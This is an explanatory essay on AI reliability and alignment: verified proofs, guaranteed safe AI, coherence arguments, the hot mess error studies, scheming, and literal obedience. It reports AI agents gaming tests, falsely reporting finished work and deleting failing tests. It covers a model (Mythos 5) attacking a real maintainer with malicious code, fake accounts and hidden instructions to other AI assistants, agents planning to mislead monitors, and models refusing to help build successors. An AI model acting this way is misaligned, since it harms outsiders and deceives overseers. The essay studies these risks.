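The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, was a larger test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Several kernels had accepted the proof, and dozens of people had compiled the code, so a hardware fault is a very unlikely explanation. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for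 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis for Lean's main mathematical library, which made it easy to trust.

Quantum Yang–Mills theory has no such ready-made statement. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI's proof establishes that it exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians spent weeks on the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first the two did not quite match, because OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to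 show that the object it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the construction passed. It also judged that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which Lean does not check.

A written proof and its Lean version can also differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to certain equations of fluid flow can break down. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. If the Lean statement of the theorem is right, the theorem still holds, but the Lean check does not show that the written argument is correct.

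That matters because people learn from the explanation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after OpenAI's release that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards one of the results. She compared its proof to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that nobody should believe a proof that no one understands. Lean has made it reasonable to believe such a proof, but mathematicians cannot build on its ideas until somebody works out what they are.

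### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want similar assurance about AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit. Omohundro, who had told audiences in 2007 that machines should write provably correct software, made a related proposal with the physicist Max Tegmark in 2023.

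Suppose an AI designs a controller for an electricity grid. The world model would give the range of loads each line might carry after each switching decision, allowing for weather and demand. The specification might be that no line ever exceeds its safe load. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, since a checker would reject any controller without a valid proof.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two components for the dangers that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that threats such as an engineered disease involve biology too complicated to model in the necessary detail. The specification is just as difficult, because no one has a mathematical definition of harm or manipulation. Experience with simpler systems, such as the Ariane 5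 and the verified systems that Fonseca's team studied, supports the critics.

Dalrymple and his colleagues accept that any guarantee is relative to the world model, but reply that the model can be inexact as long as it allows for everything that might plausibly happen. They add that a specification for one job can rule out particular harms without defining human values as a whole. If monitoring shows that the world has departed from the model, a simpler backup system can take over. AI systems could also draft the models and specifications for people to review.

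This reply is convincing for an electricity grid, where engineers designed most of the parts and can measure the loads, but much less convincing for an AI that writes emails. If the model allowed for everything a recipient might do after reading a message, almost no message could be proved harmless. If the model left something out, an AI searching for plans that pass the verifier might well find one that passes only because of the omission.

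In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a method that considers many theories of the world instead of depending on a single model. It weights each theory by how well it fits the evidence, and blocks an action if it is too likely to cause harm under any sufficiently plausible theory. The guarantee holds only if a correct theory is among those considered, and exact calculation over so many theories is impractical. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the approach with a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led.

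The most visible progress has been in producing proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Con-leche, a verified program of the kind that De Millo and his colleagues thought nobody would have good reason to trust, was ready less than three months after Breitner began working on the problem. There has been no comparable breakthrough in world models or specifications. A proof checker cannot show that a model of an electricity grid, let alone of a person, is accurate, because that requires measurement.

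## Must a very capable AI be consistent in what it pursues?

A checked proof can make an AI's conclusions reliable, but it doesn't determine what the AI will try to do. Many arguments about dangerous AI depend on the assumption that a very capable system will pursue one consistent goal, because agents with inconsistent preferences waste things they value. This waste gives a capable AI a reason to become more consistent, but no theorem proves that it must. Experiments on language models have had mixed results, partly because researchers have measured several kinds of consistency.

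### The coherence argument

An agent is coherent if its choices fit together as the pursuit of one consistent set of preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out the usual argument that advanced AI will be coherent:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would be better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
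2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, a sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility.

People who accept this argument often add that such an AI would probably gather resources and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

The usual argument that inconsistent agents follow dominated strategies is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it B for A and a dollar, then C for B and a dollar, then A for C and a dollar. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer than if it had refused them all. Omohundro's driver, who keeps circling between three cities, has the same problem.

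An agent that looks ahead can escape this pump. Suppose it knows there will be at most three offers and that the trader will leave as soon as the agent refuses one. It can predict that it would accept the last offer, because it prefers A to C. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead back to A, and since it prefers B to A, it refuses. It makes only the first swap, paying a dollar for B, and prefers that outcome to keeping A. Philosophers have devised more elaborate pumps for agents that know every offer in advance. Johan Gustafsson published a book of them in 2022.

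### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem that people most often cite in support of the coherence argument. It concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities, and assumes that the agent's preferences meet four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
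| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when everything else in the two lotteries is the same |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse |

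They proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if someone could give each outcome o a number u(o), its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average:

U = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, and so on. The utilities come from the agent's own choices. Suppose it prefers a holiday to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. We can assign the holiday a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between the bicycle and a 60% chance of the holiday, the bicycle has a utility of 0.6.

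The agent does not have to calculate any of this, so people say it acts "as if" it were maximising utility. The theorem also does not show whether a capable agent will meet the four conditions. Thornley points out that exploitation and dominated strategies are not part of the theorem. That part of the argument has to come from money pumps, which rest on further assumptions about how agents choose.

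### Agents that cannot compare their options

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. More likely, they would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so it cannot be an expected-utility maximiser.

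A trader could try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers the album in exchange. Then the trader offers the egg, without the dollar, for the album. The agent has no preference either way in each swap, so it might make both and lose a dollar, but its preferences don't require it to. Thornley suggests a simple policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent would refuse the egg alone and keep the album, because it has already given up the egg and a dollar.

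Thornley proves that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences. Other commonly cited theorems do not help either. The bookmaker argument behind logical induction, for example, restricts an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked completeness.

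A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the theorems do exist and that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness. The dispute is partly about what counts as a coherence theorem. Some people use the term for any result showing that avoiding a certain kind of loss requires a certain kind of consistency, and several results fit that description.

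A better reply is that gaps in an agent's preferences can leave it worse off even when nobody exploits them. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued along these lines in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent receives the egg or the album. If it gets the egg, someone will offer to swap it for the album and a dollar. If it gets the album, someone will offer the egg and a dollar. An agent that swaps only when it has a strict preference will refuse either offer. If it had committed beforehand to accept whichever offer came, it would have had the same chance of each object, plus a certain dollar.

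An agent that makes that commitment will let a difference of one dollar settle its choice between the egg and the album, just as an indifferent agent would. An agent with gaps therefore has some reason to behave more like a utility maximiser, at least when it can foresee offers like these. This is much weaker than a proof that every capable agent will close all its gaps.

### Does maximising utility mean anything?

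Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories containing exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. Even the agent in the money pump may have lost nothing if it enjoys trading in circles. So the fact that an AI maximises some utility function does not show that it will seek resources or resist shutdown.

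The argument works again if the agent cares only about certain things, such as the goods and money it ends up with. Paying three dollars to get back to A is then a loss on any reasonable reading. Companies train AI to get results, such as working software, so an AI would plausibly care about results. But that is an assumption about training, which no theorem about preferences can prove.

Katja Grace, another AI researcher, replied to Shah in 2021 that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent that is losing by its own standards has a reason to change, although the change may not be worth the effort, as with Omohundro's self-improving systems.

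The coherence argument can require a machine that does not err, because it includes the claim that an advanced AI "will not follow dominated strategies." Only an ideal reasoner could avoid every dominated strategy, since doing so would require seeing every relevant consequence of its plans. An AI that is more capable than people, but not ideal, could avoid the large and obvious losses. This supports the more modest conclusion that the AI will be fairly consistent where inconsistency would cause large losses. A trading program that earns a dollar on each trade and loses a cent to a money pump can make a large profit without ever fixing the problem.

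### The hot mess hypothesis

Some people expect AI to become more capable without becoming more consistent. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a forum post written when GPT-4 was new, argues that language models only imitate rational behaviour. A model that learns chess by predicting moves in recorded games gets the same reward whether the player wins or loses. It may play well because it imitates people who were trying to win, but it could start imitating something else. The post warns that a model might pick up a bad aim this way, such as hurting someone who had insulted it, and pursue that aim intelligently. Companies now also reward models for succeeding at tasks during training, so the argument applies less well to current systems.

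Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who now works at Anthropic, proposed a broader "hot mess" theory in 2023. It holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes harder to describe as the pursuit of a single goal. Sohl-Dickstein asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent tended to seem less coherent. The rankings were only impressions, and a large company may look less coherent than an ant mainly because it does so many more things.

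Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, looked for the same pattern in the errors of language models. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

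Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option multiple-choice questions 30 times, and both are wrong 40% of the time. One always gives the same wrong answers to the same 40 questions. The other is wrong on about 12 of its 30 attempts at every question, with its errors spread evenly over the three wrong options.

| | Same errors every time | Scattered errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all answers that are right | 60% | 60% |
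| Error-incoherence, using squared error | 0% | about 73% |
| Share of questions right if the most common answer counts | 60% | nearly 100% |

The figure for the second model is below 100% because its average answer still gives some weight to the wrong options, which counts as bias. Repeating a question exposes the scattered errors and voting on the answers removes them, but neither helps with errors that are the same every time.

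Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, SWE-bench programming tasks, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, their main measure used logarithms of probabilities, though squared errors gave similar results.

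### Longer reasoning, larger models and harder questions

The clearest finding was that, in every kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

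*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation based on the questions rather than the models. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can be made to support any of them. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers no matter who was answering. The result also does not mean that thinking longer is harmful. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

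Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion weights, on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were less consistent, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

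They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

Combining several answers reduced the inconsistency. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. For the scattered model in the table, averaging 32 answers would cut error-incoherence from 73% to about 8%. Combining answers is von Neumann's remedy for unreliable parts, and it works only where a system can try again from the same starting point, which an agent can't do once it has deleted a file or sent an email.

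Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at a complex task, it will probably fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable goal. Their blog summary gave the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, so the plant melts down.

### Criticism of the study

The LessWrong writer RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by the word. It is the share of a model's error that is random, so it does not depend on how much error there is. A model that almost never fails can score close to 100% if its few failures are random, and it could still be extremely good at pursuing a harmful goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores 0%.

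RobertM also thought the paper had emphasised the results that suited its story, since in most of its experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. He was also unimpressed by Hägele and colleagues' theoretical argument that optimisers make up a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes step by step), so nobody should expect an AI to become one without considerable effort. He quotes a rebuttal by Claude Opus 4.5 that systems that produce grammatical English are vanishingly rare too. Training picks out rare systems, and AI companies are making a considerable effort to build systems that pursue difficult tasks for a long time.

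Someone who had worked on the study agreed with several of these points. They said "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference's website still uses "incoherence", but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

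One commenter pointed out that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors is unpredictable on purpose, and the study's measure could count that as incoherence. Another commenter defended the study's relevance, arguing that an AI with strong general abilities and a wrong goal would know how to get what it wanted, so its failures should look alike. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that the AI is confused rather than pursuing a wrong goal. But an AI that hid its goal during tests would not show consistent failures either, so scattered failures are only weak evidence against a hidden wrong goal, which is the case that worries people most.

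The models in the study all came out in the first half of 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them. The trends with size come from models that were small even then, so they are a poor basis for predicting how a superhuman system would fail.

Hägele and colleagues themselves give a reason not to rely on failures being random. They note that bias can come from the training objective as well as from the model. If the objective differs from what people wanted, a more capable model will follow it more exactly, and the resulting bias may become the largest part of the error as the other parts shrink. The agent that deleted the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment was an early example.

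### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested coherence in a sense closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They asked about each pair in both orders, because a model might favour whichever option came first.

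They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their method treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average, μ, with a spread of σ. The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time. The better such utilities predict the model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

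Larger models had more definite preferences, and utility functions fitted those preferences better. The larger models also had fewer of the cycles that a money pump exploits. A model that chose by tossing a coin would have a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

This finding is compatible with the hot mess study because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make scattered mistakes in physics. The two studies also suggest different risks. A model with stable preferences might steadily pursue goals its developers never intended. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models valued themselves above some people.

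Later work has confirmed the basic pattern but cast doubt on what it means. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. It also reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour, so a model that says it prefers an outcome may not work harder to bring it about.

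*Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a more demanding test. Its researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each a series of statements that change step by step, and compared every step with 30 fixed statements. A ladder might run from a mild headache to a severe migraine. A model that would accept the migraine to avoid some other harm should also accept the mild headache to avoid that harm. On this test, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored only 58.6%. Whether a model reasoned before answering affected coherence more than its size did.

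Researchers may disagree partly because they treat the remaining inconsistency in models' preferences differently. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that Mazeika and colleagues counted it as random variation, and argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which it works. If a model favoured one outcome as a tutor and another as a legal assistant, its average preferences might look consistent but would not predict what it did in either role.

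### A model that attacked a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was on and the usual cyber safeguards were off, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

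During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

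After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would break the rules and harm someone. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

All the models in this experiment except Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, six of the seven, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

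Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have had the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think training that favours finishing tasks may be the cause, though they lacked the training information needed to confirm this.

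Mythos 5 was incoherent in the sense that its actions did not match its own judgement about harm. It was still highly consistent by Hägele and colleagues' standard, since it made the same wrong choice in nearly every sample of the edited replays, so voting among 25 copies would not have prevented the attack. The model did not need to be an ideal reasoner to keep pursuing its task. Better reasoning about the evidence would have counted against attacking, and its mistakes helped it continue because they all favoured attacking.

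Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Opus 4.8 did so in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the statement that its tool results were fabricated.

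Newer Anthropic models had low rates, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the newer models' apparent improvement came from being safer and how much from being better at recognising the test. The scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are less reassuring than they look, because when these models stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mainly cited the difficulty of carrying it out.

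## Which other alignment arguments need an AI that does not slip?

Mythos 5 reasoned badly about whether its target was real and kept attacking, so an AI can be dangerous without being a flawless reasoner. Most other familiar warnings about advanced AI need only an AI much more capable than people, even though they seem to describe one that never slips. It keeps its goals through every redesign, hides its intentions, anticipates every countermeasure, or follows a careless order to the letter. Optimists depend more on near-perfect reliability if they expect AI to solve the alignment problem and plan to rely on its answers.

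### Keeping its goals through self-improvement

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. A page on the book's website, *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, argues that an AI able to redesign itself will fix whatever it considers a flaw at the time. If it starts out indifferent to human welfare, it will probably not consider that indifference a flaw, and becoming more intelligent will not necessarily make it kinder.

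To try to keep its goals, an AI needs only to foresee that changing them would make its present goals harder to achieve. Succeeding is much harder, because small unnoticed changes can build up over many modifications, and Löb's theorem limits what an AI can prove about its successor. A fallible AI may therefore end up with goals it would once have rejected.

Failing to preserve its goals would not make an AI safe, because an accidental change is unlikely to produce concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to change as it reflects on them, and they warn that any vaguely humane goals its developers managed to give it could disappear in an afternoon. If AIs preserve their goals unreliably, that is more reason to doubt that good goals will last than to doubt that bad goals will do harm.

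In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that a more capable successor with different goals would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons it would threaten people. An AI that cannot align its successors therefore has a reason not to build them, which Salib found somewhat reassuring.

Suppose an AI that makes paper clips trains a successor with a copy of its own reward. If the reward counts only the clips that each system makes itself, the two compete for metal. Sharing a single reward does not solve the problem, because an AI may not value what its training rewarded. The first AI might have come to value bending wire because that was how it earned its reward, while the successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting, which the first AI would regard as a waste of metal. The first AI could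 not simply copy its real goals across either, since they are spread over billions of weights that it may understand no better than its developers do.

Salib expected AIs to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later to align the improved versions. Recognising the danger requires only some of the knowledge needed for self-improvement, and there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is both capable and aligned. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could influence it.

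One reply is that many improvements hardly threaten an AI's goals. It could run the same weights on faster chips, use better software tools, or make temporary copies and delete them after each task. Salib answered that copies could become rivals, and that an AI running at enormous speed might develop new priorities. These risks seem small for modest upgrades, though the gains may be smaller too.

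Another reply is that an AI might accept the risk. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim argues that AIs have little to gain from helping, because companies will discard each model once they have a better one. But a model that expects deletion anyway has less to lose from a successor that shares only some of its goals. Commenters on the post disagreed about what AIs would do. One described a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs refused to build superintelligences they did not expect to control. Another pointed out that AIs could face the same race as people, since a rival company's AI might go ahead, and that this would put them under pressure to believe their alignment methods worked.

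Current models help train their successors when researchers ask them to. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This shows that a model can work on a successor without first solving alignment in general, although Salib had independent self-improvement in mind. Salib's argument also depends on the AI being careful enough to notice the danger and correctly judge that it cannot control the result, because an AI that overestimated its skill at alignment would go ahead with improving itself.

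### Hiding its aims

A misaligned AI might behave well while people are watching and pursue its own aims later, which researchers call scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, defines a scheming agent as one that "covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective". In the most alarming version of the idea, the AI never reveals that it is scheming.

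No fallible system could hide its aims for long. If a model has ten million conversations a day and reveals its aims in one conversation in a million, it slips ten times a day. All its copies share the same weights, so a single slip could be evidence against every copy.

But the developers still have to find the slip and understand it. Suppose an automatic monitor catches all ten slips but also flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Reviewers would receive about 10,010 flagged conversations a day. If they have time to read 100, they will see a slip about once every ten days, and they might dismiss it as a hallucination. So if an AI's slips look like ordinary mistakes, it does not have to conceal its aims perfectly.

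Bowkis and colleagues observe that misalignment is currently often easy to catch because models state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. When Chen and colleagues had AI agents do alignment research, a monitor read the agents' reasoning and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In eight of the 39, the agent was trying to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals and wrote down how it planned to do so. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

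A commenter on Manheim's post suggested that mistakes might make AIs reveal themselves too early. Just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value, the first AI to try to take power may be the one that most overestimated its chances, and its failure would warn everyone else. Someone replied that developers will block many of the weaker attempts, so the first attempt to get past them may come from an AI strong enough to succeed. An AI that could judge its chances well would also wait longer.

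The danger therefore depends on whether an AI can hide its aims until it can act on them. That requires good judgement about when to take risks and some luck, but not perfection.

### Errors that nobody can predict

People who discuss superintelligence often assume that nobody could outwit it. Yudkowsky stated this assumption more precisely on Arbital, a website where he explained ideas about alignment. The page *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to you, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance".

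For beliefs, this means that you cannot tell in which direction the agent is wrong. If A is its estimate of some quantity X, then by your own best judgement its expected error is zero:

E[X − A | everything you know] = 0.

A superintelligence could not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But you should not expect it to forget that hydrogen is light and so give an estimate that is 10% too low, because if you can think of that correction, it can too.

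Efficiency is different from accuracy. Suppose one forecaster's estimates are typically off by 20% in no pattern that you can detect, and another's are always 2% too low. The second is much more accurate, but if you know the pattern, you can improve on every estimate, so only the first is efficient relative to you.

An agent's actions are efficient relative to you if its strategy serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, the player should look for what they have missed. Carlsen is efficient relative to that player without being infallible. The chess program Stockfish can find real mistakes in his games, so he is not efficient relative to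 it.

The idea helps rule out careless predictions. If someone predicts that an efficient AI will make paper clips by a certain method, and you can easily think of a better one, the AI will not use the worse method. It may not use yours either, since it may have found an even better one.

A commenter on Arbital argued that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The argument assumes that it corrects any bias it knows about and that it predicts its own remaining errors better than people can. If people could predict one of its errors, the superintelligence could predict it too and would already have corrected it. The conclusion follows, but it depends mostly on the second assumption. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that was far stronger than him in normal play. Another program had searched for the Go program's weaknesses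 and found that it often failed to detect when an opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. People could therefore predict one of the Go program's errors even though it was superhuman on average. The first assumption can also fail, as it did when Mythos 5 continued an attack that it had judged to be harmful.

Another commenter objected that arguments about superintelligence rarely need efficiency, because an AI smarter than people in some ways could be just as hard to keep safe as one smarter in every way. The reply defended efficiency as a plausible result of enough cognitive power, but conceded that it is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". For example, Arbital notes that companies can persist for years in mistakes that outsiders recognise, yet such a company can still drive its competitors out of business.

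Efficiency does matter to anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence by exploiting a blind spot. Counting on finding one would be reckless, but nobody has shown that a superintelligence would have no blind spots.

### Following a badly worded instruction

Salib retells the best-known story about literal obedience, in which a factory owner tells a powerful AI to make as many paper clips as possible and takes a nap. He wakes to find that it has stripped the planet of metal and is about to extract the iron from his blood. The story resembles the old picture of a computer as a machine that follows instructions exactly, however foolish they are.

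An AI could fail to do what its user meant for two different reasons. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to make all of a program's tests pass, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. It may have misunderstood, in which case a clearer instruction should solve the problem. Or it may have understood what the programmer wanted but learned in training to get passing results by any available means, so a clearer instruction might change little.

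Misunderstanding has become a less convincing explanation as language models have improved. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Anthropic's written principles for Claude depend on the model understanding terms like "helpful" and "harmless". The agents that Chen and colleagues caught cheating understood some of the rules well enough to plan excuses for breaking them. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples. These rates alone do not show whether a model misunderstood, but a user is unlikely to have asked for a false report.

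Training can produce behaviour that looks like literal obedience even when the AI has been given no instruction. In a case Salib describes, programmers penalised game-playing AIs for losing, and the AIs found complicated sequences of actions that crashed the game just before they would have lost. This happened because the training procedure favoured whatever avoided the penalty, not because the AIs misread an order.

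Training also does not reliably produce an AI that pursues the literal objective. Researchers rewarded another game-playing AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training, there were always fewer keys than chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, whereas an AI pursuing the literal objective would have collected only the half it needed.

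*Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, explains hallucination in a similar way. A user wants a legal brief that will stand up in court, but training to predict text rewards a model for producing what a confident lawyer would write. Real briefs cite cases and almost never admit ignorance, so a brief with an invented case resembles a real one more closely than "I don't know" does. Asking the model to admit ignorance may not be enough to overcome this.

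One of Salib's examples even depends on an AI that knows it can be wrong. A powerful AI told to remove all the dust from a room and leave the furniture intact might use a large share of the world's resources to check repeatedly for a missed speck. An AI that could not make mistakes would know when it had finished and would not need to keep checking.

The literal version of the paper clip story depends on an AI that follows the wording of its goal very precisely, and current training does not produce such an AI. The more general worry depends only on an AI that is good at getting results and has learned to give too little weight to what people meant.

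### Handing alignment research to AI

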